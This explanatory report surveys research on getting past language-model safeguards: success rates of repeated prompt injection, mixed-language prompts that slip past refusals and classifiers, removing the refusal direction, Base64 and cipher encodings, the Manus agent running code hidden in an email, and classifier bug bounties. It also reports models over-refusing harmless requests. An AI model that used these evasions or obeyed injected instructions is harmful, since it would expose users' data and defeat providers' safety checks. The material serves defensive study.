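Developers report this risk very differently. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and after 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score against known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta had no figures by number of attempts for its Llama models.

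Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

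By July 2026 the figures were much lower, though on a different test. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The rates within 15 attempts were 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped develop this benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

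The next table compares measured rates with those the formula predicts if every case is equally hard. It includes results for an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. It also includes a small study of two OpenAI models, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026), which took about 65 harmful requests that each model had refused and reworded each one 25 times.

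| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reworded requests | 4.4% | 25 | 67% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, reworded requests | 5.3% | 25 | 74% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5, injection | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, injection | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
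| Opus 5, injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are always lower than predicted, as expected if some cases are much harder than others. In Heverin's study, the models never complied with reworded requests for malware code, but they at least partly answered 16 percent (GPT-4o) and 24 percent (GPT-4.1) of the reworded requests for the text of a ransom note. Some of his rewordings asked only for a general description, so a partial answer was not always a failure.

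The table also shows that a developer can't calculate the risk of many attempts from the rate for one. Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate implies that almost every case would break within 100 attempts, but more than a third withstood all 100. The developer has to make the repeated attempts and publish the results.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains the same attacks for every model. The benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores. A good score on an old set can mean the model has become safer in general, or only that its developer has trained it to resist attacks of that kind.

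Fixed test sets also tend to leave out the attacks that are most useful against a particular model. More than half of AdvGLUE's successful word-level variants fooled the surrogate model they targeted but not the others, and Wang and colleagues discarded them. That makes sense for a test shared by many models, but an attacker usually targets one model and would use a variant that works only on that model.

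An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. The chance p can therefore rise over successive attempts, and the formula for a fixed p may underestimate the risk. One of Anthropic's system cards has a separate section on adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browser use. But the value of an adaptive test is limited by the skill of its attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker combining several known techniques succeeded 1 percent of the time, which doesn't show how the model would do against a new technique.

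Even if no attack succeeds in testing, some may succeed in use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will meet, attacks could succeed in up to 2.3 percent of them (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Attackers don't choose situations at random, so even that limit may be too low.

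Willison (2026) makes a similar point about a system that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He thinks training against injection has made attacks much harder, but that the 6,000 failures don't guarantee that the system would withstand a more sophisticated approach. Even attackers of the same skill could succeed with more tries. The 6,000 failures are compatible with a 0.05 percent chance of success per try, and at that rate the probability that at least one of another 10,000 tries would succeed is about 99 percent.

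### What a defender can do

A provider can reduce the number of tries or the chance that each one succeeds. Rate limits cap the number of tries. If p is 0.1 percent, a limit of ten tries keeps the attacker's chance of success at about 1 percent. But the limit applies to an account, not a person, so someone with 1,000 accounts gets 10,000 tries. Limits on an attacker's account also do little against prompt injection, because the attacker can send the same text to 10,000 people, whose assistants each read it once under their own user's account. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer faces no rate limit.

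Account monitoring uses the attacker's failures as evidence. At a p of 0.1 percent, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, and nearly all of them leave a refused request in the provider's records. Suppose that each failed try has a chance d of getting the account closed. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With d at 1 percent, the attacker's chance of success is about 9 percent, compared with near certainty for an attacker who can continue indefinitely. Monitoring therefore helps even when it misses 99 percent of individual tries. But some honest users also send several versions of a refused question, for example because they think the model misunderstood them, and a strict system would close their accounts too.

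A classifier that checks the model's outputs reduces p, the chance that a single try succeeds. If it misses 5 percent of harmful answers, p falls from 0.1 percent to 0.005 percent, and the chance of success within 10,000 tries falls from 99.995 percent to 39 percent. An output classifier has an advantage against misspelled requests because the model usually still answers in normal spelling. But this calculation holds only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the attacker can get the model to write its answer in an unusual form, the same try may get past both the model and the classifier.

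These measures work best together, since a lower p forces the attacker to try more times, which gives monitoring more chances to detect the attack. Some risk remains, and how much is acceptable depends on what a single success can do. Willison advises against using a model in any live system where one successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

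## Prompts that mix languages

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one conversation, often in one sentence. Some linguists call a switch inside a sentence "code-mixing", but studies of language models mostly treat the two terms as synonyms. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) describes code-switching as normal for millions of people on social media and messaging apps. For example, someone who speaks Hindi and English may put English nouns into Hindi sentences and type the Hindi in Latin letters.

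In most mixed sentences, one language, which linguists call the matrix language, supplies the grammar and word order, and the other, the embedded language, supplies words or phrases. In "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", English is the matrix language and the Korean for "warm-up set" is embedded. Speakers tend to switch at points where the word orders of the two languages match, so the mixing is much less random than a typing error.

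A model can misunderstand a mixed-language prompt, or understand it and reply in a language the user didn't expect. It can also comply with a harmful request in mixed languages that it would refuse in English. These problems need separate tests, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Understanding mixed text

*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading comprehension, general knowledge and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in the English text with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. Every model lost accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 70 percent to 66 or 67 percent, and the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 59 percent to between 48 and 52 percent.

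A second method, which replaced about 20 percent of the words at random, did about the same harm as the first or slightly less. The researchers had expected it to do more because it ignored grammar. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of words, so the comparison doesn't settle whether grammatical switches are easier for a model.

When Mohamed and colleagues put English nouns into text in other languages, accuracy often rose. The table compares the mixed versions with the single-language versions.

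| Model and other language | Other language only | Other language with English nouns | English with the other language's nouns | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B, Arabic | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, Arabic | 38% | 44% | 48% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, Arabic | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, German | 67% | 67% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B, German | 68% | 68% | 66% | 69% |

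With Arabic, the models scored higher on both kinds of mixed text than on pure Arabic, but lower than on pure English. Most of the asymmetry therefore arises because these models are better at English, so English nouns help and Arabic nouns hurt. The two large models are almost as good in German as in English, yet they scored 1 or 2 points lower on English text with German nouns than even on pure German. That small loss is probably closer to the effect of mixing itself.

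A newer paper, *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), covers more languages. It used human-annotated questions in 16 language pairs, both in their original scripts and in transliteration, and found that performance fell by about 11 percent on average. Models did better on densely mixed text than on lightly mixed text, which again suggests that the harm does not grow in proportion to the amount of mixing.

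Telling models to expect mixed-language text had inconsistent effects in *Lost in the Mix*. The largest Qwen model's score rose to between 70 and 72 percent, above its score on plain English, while the largest Llama model's score fell to between 50 and 64 percent. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 14,600 mixed-language examples was more reliable, but recovered only 3 or 4 points.

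### Replies in the wrong language

People who mix languages in their prompts rarely say which language they want the reply in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real Korean–English conversations with chatbots and found that users specified the reply language in only 45 of them, about 13 percent.

To test whether models can use that context, the researchers wrote 537 questions with either English or Korean as the matrix language. Native speakers judged which language each reply should be in, and the researchers kept only questions on which at least two of three agreed. For more than 92 percent of the questions, the annotators said that a reply in the wrong language would at least lead them to specify the language next time. A harder set of 1,110 prompts combined an instruction in one language with a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English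 article probably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English letter wants the letter to stay in English.

Across five models, 61 to 86 percent of replies to the simpler questions and 58 to 68 percent of replies to the harder ones were in the expected language. When the prompt named the language, nearly all replies were in the right language, so the models could write in both languages but were poor at choosing between them without that instruction.

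On the simpler questions, almost all the errors were failures to reply in English when English was the matrix language. When Korean was the matrix language, the models replied in Korean more than 99 percent of the time. The table shows the share of English replies when English was the matrix language, first without guidance and then with an instruction to use the matrix language.

| Model | No guidance | With the rule | With the rule and four examples |
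|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

A few Korean words were often enough to make the strongest models answer an English question in Korean. When English questions contained Chinese words, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8 percent of the time. The bias towards the inserted language also appeared with Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the only cause. Gupta and colleagues emphasise the opposite problem, in which models revert to English.

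The models seemed to rely on superficial cues. They were more likely to reply in Korean when more of the characters were Korean, or when the last word was. In the Qwen and OLMo families, training on human preferences strengthened the bias towards Korean. Developers want a model to answer Korean speakers in Korean, and the models may have learned this too broadly.

Oh and colleagues then trained OLMo on 1,079 pairs of replies, one in the right language and one in the wrong language. Correct replies rose by 8 or 9 points for English questions with Korean words (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures) and by about 16 points for English questions with Chinese words, which the training had not included. On the harder set, results improved when the instruction was in Korean but got slightly worse when it was in English. For now, the safest option for users who mix languages is to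 name the language they want for the reply.

### PLACES: red-teaming in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested ten models with harmful requests that each combined up to ten languages. They report 46.7 percent more successful attacks than with standard requests in English. Hardly anyone writes in ten languages at once, so the result shows a weakness to deliberate attack more than a risk in ordinary use. The models tested are also now old.

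In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in more natural language. The team, led by Google DeepMind, worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. After workshops on AI safety, more than 500 students wrote prompts for seven image generators in whatever languages they preferred. The researchers encouraged prompts that looked harmless but might produce a harmful image. The students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, which included about 20,500 different prompts. Roughly 20 percent of these prompts mixed languages within a sentence.

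The researchers then gave the mixed prompts to two safety classifiers: ShieldGemma, which detects harmful requests, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. For comparison, they translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the classifiers again.

| Verdict on the two versions | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |
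| Safe when mixed, unsafe in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe when mixed, safe in English | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the second row and conclude that mixing languages can get a prompt past a filter. ShieldGemma called 5.46 percent of the English versions unsafe, but it passed 39 percent of these when the prompts mixed languages. For Perspective API, the share that passed was about 25 percent.

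That is true for individual prompts. A prompt about a man serving pork in a "masjid" passed the classifier, which flagged the same prompt with the word "mosque". However, the third row shows almost as many changes the other way. The classifier flagged a prompt about a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, but not its translation. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90 percent of the mixed prompts and 5.46 percent of the translations, a difference of 0.56 points. The difference for Perspective API was 0.30 points.

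Such small differences could be due to chance. If the comparison covered about 4,100 prompts, or 20 percent of the total, and changes in both directions were equally likely, a gap as large as ShieldGemma's would arise about 6 percent of the time. One as large as Perspective API's would arise more than half the time. The students also submitted only prompts that had produced an image, so the data exclude mixed prompts that the generators' own filters blocked. This could make the mixed versions look safer than their translations.

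The study also has no independent judgement of which prompts were harmful. The students labelled the images, and many of the prompts were harmless by design. A changed verdict therefore shows that the classifier was inconsistent, but not which verdict was wrong. On this evidence, mixing languages makes both classifiers less predictable and at most slightly more likely to let prompts through. An attacker can still exploit this by trying several mixtures, and an ordinary user may get an unexplained refusal.

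### Mixed languages in speech

Some newer models accept speech directly. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine of them with synthetic recordings of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The recordings used English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, alone or in pairs.

The models refused 81.5 percent of harmful requests in one language, 79.3 percent of those that mixed English with another language, and 69.8 percent of those that mixed two non-English languages. They complied at least partly with 16.4, 17.0 and 20.9 percent, respectively. The remaining replies were off-topic, and their share rose from 2.0 percent for requests in one language to 9.3 percent for those that mixed two non-English languages. Off-topic replies therefore account for most of the drop in refusals.

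Mixing English with another language made very little difference. Pairs without English had a larger effect, but some of it may come from the absence of English rather than the mixing, because the average for single languages includes English, in which most models were safest. Comparing these pairs with French, German, Italian and Spanish alone would separate the two causes. The rise in compliance is also less certain than the fall in refusals, because the model that scored the replies agreed with human annotators least often on pairs without English (76.7 percent), mostly because it was unclear whether a reply was harmful or merely off-topic.

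The models also understood mixed-language requests less well. They answered 70.9 percent of harmless requests in one language, but 55.7 percent in language pairs without English. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that if poor comprehension were the only problem, the models should also have answered fewer harmful requests. Instead they answered more, as mismatched generalisation would predict. The exception was SALMoNN, which could barely transcribe speech. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 24.8 to 10.7 percent, perhaps because it no longer understood them.

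### Why refusals weaken

The most common explanation is that developers write most of their safety training data in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and measured how often three open models complied. Each request used only one language.

| Language | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B |
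|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, has much less training text than the others. Some of the apparent compliance in Yoruba may be confused replies that neither refuse nor help, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The high rates in Korean suggest that the amount of text in a language isn't the only factor.

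A second explanation is that tokenizers split words from many languages into small pieces, which could make a harmful word harder for the model to recognise. This may contribute in written text, especially in non-Latin scripts, but it doesn't explain the results for speech, since most of those models process the sound without transcribing it first. Script also had no consistent effect on comprehension in *Lost in the Mix*. The largest Llama model did slightly better on English questions containing Arabic and Chinese nouns than on those containing French and German nouns.

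Mixing languages may also dilute the signal from the words that make a request recognisably harmful. The change from "mosque" to "masjid" fits this explanation, and SpeechJBB tests it more directly. Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted nonsense words around the important terms but kept every original word. Average compliance rose from 18.4 percent to 24.6 percent at the highest level of insertion. The models rarely gave the nonsense words a harmful meaning, so the added words probably made the request harder to recognise as harmful. But dilution alone would make filters miss more mixed prompts, so it doesn't explain why the PLACES classifiers often became stricter.

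Any explanation also has to fit what Wang and colleagues found inside the models. They compared the internal values for harmful and harmless requests and calculated a refusal direction:

refusal direction = average values for harmful requests − average values for harmless requests

The further a model's internal values for a request lie along a particular direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Researchers calculated this direction from English requests and removed that component from the model's values, which sharply raised compliance in every language tested. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests also worked, with compliance near or above 90 percent in most cases. Adding the direction lowered compliance. Gemma's fell to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

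The models therefore don't seem to need a separate refusal mechanism for each language. A shared mechanism can still fail if harmful requests in some languages activate it too weakly. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3 along the refusal direction. If harmful requests in English score 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the model refuses almost all of them. If harmful requests in another language average 3.5 with the same spread, it fails to refuse about 31 percent of them, even though the refusal direction is the same.

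Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. In their plots, harmful requests that the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. Their numerical evidence is weaker. They used the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. For harmful and harmless requests in Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. The score evidently misses something important, such as where the groups lie relative to the point at which the model refuses.

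The researchers also left out harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse when they calculated the direction in each language. The result therefore shows that refusals work similarly across languages when they occur, but it is weaker evidence about requests that never trigger one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines the question in languages with little training data. It also points out that what a model should refuse can depend on culture and law, and so can't be determined from a shared direction.

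A model whose safety training was mostly in English can still have a refusal direction shared across languages. The training could teach it to refuse in any language but leave it worse at recognising requests it should refuse in some of them. Nobody has yet tested this directly on sentences that mix languages.

### Translation and multilingual safety training

A provider can translate a prompt into English before screening it, which gives the classifier text closer to its training data. In PLACES, this would have caught the 2.13 percent of prompts that ShieldGemma flagged only in English but missed the 1.57 percent it flagged only when mixed. Screening both versions and blocking a prompt if either is flagged would catch both groups, but the share of blocked prompts would rise from 4.9 to 7.0 percent with ShieldGemma and from 20.6 to 25.9 percent with Perspective API. This would burden multilingual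 users, because the classifier would have two chances to block a mixed prompt but only one to block an English prompt.

Translation is also least reliable in languages with little training text, where safety gaps tend to be largest. It can't supply missing cultural knowledge either. One student in Ghana objected when an English prompt produced an image of a man waving with his left hand, a gesture people there consider rude.

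Asking the model itself to translate can have a much bigger downside. Ceccatelli and colleagues told their speech models to restate unclear input as a coherent English request and check its intent before answering. The table shows the share of requests that four of the models answered, averaged over all the languages and mixtures.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
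|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 9.7% | 83.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 7.7% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6% | 3.3% | 74.9% | 14.1% |
| Voxtral | 48.3% | 21.8% | 83.4% | 22.0% |

GPT-4o became almost useless for harmless requests but hardly any safer. These requests were on topics similar to the harmful ones, so the loss would probably be smaller in everyday use. The experiment combined translation with a check of intent, and the check may have caused much of the loss. A less intrusive design would give the classifier a translated copy and the model the original prompt, so that a bad translation could not distort the answer.

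Multilingual safety training is more promising because it could help models recognize harmful requests without an extra step for each message. OLA's results suggest that a small amount of training in one language pair can help with another, though that training concerned the language of the reply, not safety. Wang and colleagues recommend making harmful and harmless requests easier for the model to tell apart, but they did not test a method for doing so.

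Safety training on mixed-language prompts needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If mixed languages appear mainly in examples the model should refuse, it may learn to treat the mixing itself as a warning sign. Developers should report both the harmful requests the model answered and the harmless ones it refused, for each language and common mixture, including text in Latin letters from languages formally written in another script.

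## Requests written in Base64 and other codes

Unlike a prompt in an unfamiliar language, encoded text may not look like language at all, yet some models read it almost as well as plain English. This makes it difficult to handle for any safeguard that inspects a message before the model processes it.

An encoding is a public rule for writing the same information in other symbols, while a cipher is a rule for hiding a message. To read a message in most ciphers, the reader must know or guess a key.

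### "Hi!" in 24 bits

Programs use Base64, a common encoding, to send images and other files through systems built for text, such as email. Its 64 symbols, numbered from 0, are the capital letters, the small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". Numbering 64 symbols takes six bits (ones and zeros), and a byte has eight, so three bytes become exactly four symbols. For example, the three bytes of "Hi!" become "SGkh".

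| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Characters | H, i, ! |
| Byte values | 72, 105, 33 |
| Eight bits for each byte | 01001000 01101001 00100001 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 010010 000110 100100 100001 |
| Values of the groups | 18, 6, 36, 33 |
| Symbols with those numbers | S, G, k, h |

Anyone who recognises "SGkh" as Base64 can decode it without a key, but a program that searches for the string "Hi!" will miss it. Searching for "SGkh" as well would not help much, because the same word can appear in three different forms, depending on where it starts in a group of three bytes. Adding a space in front, for example, moves every bit eight places along and changes the message to "IEhpIQ==" (the equals signs fill up the last group).

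### How a model learns to read codes

Models can learn Base64 during pretraining, without separate teaching. The encoding appears in web pages, program code and saved emails, and tutorials often print a string next to its plain version. Knowing how to convert between the two helps a model predict such pages, and pretraining optimizes for prediction. Models have few examples to learn from when a code rarely appears in the training text.

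Models decode less exactly than a program does. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o mini turned an enciphered "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations". The model seems to have decoded part of the text and guessed likely words for the rest.

A small safety classifier may have learned fewer codes than the model it guards, so it may pass a string that the model can easily read. Many assistants can also run programs, and a short program decodes Base64 perfectly. The harmful text then appears only after the check, and even a model that can't decode anything itself may receive it.

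### Five models and nine ciphers

Maskey and colleagues asked 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large to decode text written with nine methods. These were four substitution ciphers, which replace letters, one transposition cipher, which reorders them, two encodings and two modern encryption algorithms. They did not test Base64. For each method they prepared 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful responses, and gave the models one solved example.

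The study measures instruction refusal and generation safety. Instruction refusal is the difference between how well a model decodes harmless texts and how well it decodes harmful instructions. Generation safety is the same difference, but with harmful responses in place of harmful instructions. A large difference in generation safety is good because it means the model avoids writing harmful text. Maskey and colleagues treat a large difference in instruction refusal as overcaution, because the prompt only asks the model to decode the instructions, which it can do without following them.

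The models could hardly read five of the nine methods, so the safety analysis covers only the two encodings and two simple substitution ciphers. The table shows the share of texts written in one of the substitution ciphers that each model decoded without error.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 95% |
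| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 30% | 51% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Across the four methods, Claude averaged 25 points on instruction refusal and 20 on generation safety, while GPT-4o averaged 6 and 1. GPT-4o therefore decoded harmful text almost as readily as harmless text.

Some of the differences come from mistakes rather than refusals. Maskey and colleagues also used BLEU, a score that measures how well sequences of words match. A refusal scores about zero on both exact match and BLEU, but a single wrong letter fails the exact match and barely changes BLEU. In the table, GPT-4o mini's exact-match score was 28 points lower for harmful instructions than for harmless texts, but its BLEU score fell only from 83 to 75 percent, so it was mostly making small errors. Claude's BLEU score fell from 100 to 65 percent, so it probably refused about a third of the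 instructions.

The harmful responses were also very mild. Most were encoded opening lines such as "Sure, here is how you make a bomb", with no directions after them. GPT-4o's 95 percent shows that it would write such a line, but not that it would have continued. Maskey and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that asked GPT models to carry out an encoded request succeeded up to 88 percent of the time.

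### Ability and exposure

Gemini and Mistral, the two weakest decoders, behaved as mismatched generalisation predicts for models that can't read a code. They hardly reproduced any harmful text, but they could hardly reproduce harmless text either, so their low rates can't be used to judge their safety training. GPT-4o decoded far more of the harmful responses than GPT-4o mini, so in this pair the more capable model was also more vulnerable.

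Claude's results show that decoding ability alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses. Claude was the best decoder of the five models and also refused the most, but its refusals depended on the code. It decoded harmless texts almost perfectly from both substitution ciphers and from the more familiar of the two encodings. On harmful instructions, its BLEU score was about 65 percent for that encoding and one of the ciphers, but 89 percent for the other cipher. Since Claude could read all three codes, it seems to have refused much less often in the cipher with the higher score, as the hypothesis predicts.

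This is still a fairly weak test, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which codes Claude's safety training included, and because a model that decodes a text writes it out in plain English, where ordinary safety training can take effect. Asking the model to answer in code as well would be a harder test. Maskey and colleagues' claim that models read only the codes in their pretraining data is also an inference from the results. The encoding that every model failed on was rare, but it also multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight, and either could explain the failure.

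*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) offers some independent support. It tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in August and September 2025. Setups that were better at identifying a disguised intention could also be more likely to produce output that carried it out. Schwarz, who works alone, notes exceptions and presents the results as a snapshot of that period.

### Safeguards before and after the model

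Maskey and colleagues added six safeguards to GPT-4o, one at a time. Like the previous table, the next one gives the share of texts decoded without error for the same cipher.

| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| Filter for improbable text | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Breaking up the tokens | 88% | 76% | 94% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% | 93% |
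| Reminder to be responsible | 88% | 72% | 94% |
| Model checks its own answer | 94% | 10% | 5% |
| Llama Guard on input and answer | 91% | 7% | 23% |

The filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case the small GPT-2 from 2019. Enciphered English is highly improbable under GPT-2, so the filter blocked nearly all of it, including harmless sentences about exercise or the weather. It passed nearly everything written in the more familiar encoding, harmful or not. The filter responds to how unusual the characters are, regardless of what the message means.

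Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, made almost no difference when it screened only the encoded input. When it also checked the decoded answer, the rate at which GPT-4o exactly reproduced harmful responses fell from 95 to 23 percent. The classifier was the same, so the improvement came from giving it decoded text.

The study overstates the harm from one safeguard and the benefit of another. It reports that breaking up the tokens makes harmful responses easier to produce, but GPT-4o decoded 89 percent of the harmful responses in the familiar encoding without this safeguard and 90 percent with it. The comparison looks bad because the figure for harmless texts in that encoding fell from 86 to 29 percent. The study also credits the reminder with a modest improvement of 7 points in instruction refusal, but GPT-4o had 6 points without it.

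Maskey and colleagues object that the two checks on answers also blocked decoded harmful instructions. Whether this is an error depends on the user. A moderator who wants to know what a suspicious message contains has a good reason to decode it, while a provider may accept losing such uses. Maskey and colleagues would prefer the input check to warn the model, which would then decode the message but refuse to act on it. None of the six safeguards works this way.

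### An email to Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. It can run code on a server, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. In 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described how researchers at Salt Labs, a security group, used an email to make Manus run code its user had not requested.

The researchers started with an email that contained a hidden instruction in plain text. Manus reported it to the user as malicious. But according to Salt Labs, the agent was already trying to follow the instruction and stopped only because a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous.

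They then tried several ways of encoding the instruction and found one that got past the mechanism. The agent was apparently decoding the email only to display it, but this step ran the code inside. Manus warned the user only after the code had run. The code was a harmless test, and TechRadar reports no theft of data. Salt Labs disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says attackers can no longer exploit it.

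Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain this case well, because the agent also tried to follow the instruction when it was unencoded. The encoding got the instruction past the guard, rather than past the model's own training. A tool also did the decoding, so a model that couldn't read the encoded text might have been just as vulnerable. The defence failed because the warning came after the code had run, when it could only help with the clean-up.

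A real attacker could have done more with the same access. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the security company Menlo in which 36 percent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 percent to financial accounts. Salt Labs recommends inspecting prompts and also controlling what an agent does with its tools. A developer can, for example, run decoded content in an isolated environment with no access to the mailbox or network.

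### Screening the decoded text

Schwarz proposes treating decoded text as untrusted until a classifier has checked it again. This takes little computation for standard encodings. Software can look for strings that might be Base64, decode them, and give the result to the classifier along with the original. If the result contains another encoded string, the software can repeat the process up to some limit. In an agent, the check has to happen after a tool decodes the text and before any step acts on it.

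The software will also mistake ordinary words for code. The word "dose" consists of four valid Base64 symbols and decodes to the letter "v" and two bytes that don't form readable text. The software therefore has to test whether the decoded result looks like language or a program before flagging it, and attackers can try to fool that test too.

A fixed list of decoders also can't cover a code that the user invents and explains in the conversation. Maskey and colleagues conclude that a check on the input must understand encoded text as well as the main model does. They suggest training small models to do this by having them learn from the larger main model, but they haven't tested the idea.

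Checking the answer avoids the need for a decoder, but, as with misspelled requests, only while the model replies in plain language.

### Classifiers trained on transformed text

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers at Anthropic to recognise harmful content in many forms. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allows explaining school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these texts, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes. Each transformed text kept its original label as harmful or harmless, so the classifiers had to learn that changing the form of a harmful request doesn't make it harmless.

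One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the answer token by token so it can stop the answer partway. The researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a private code, because the output classifier might not understand a reply in that code.

They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because the system acted too late, as with Manus: a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

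That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 percent. It blocked over 95 percent of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the improved version would resist the same people.

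Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request across harmless text for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never received.

Attackers who use such disguises get less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions and applied two attacks that used fragments and disguised answers. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. They still consider the attacks worrying, since a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

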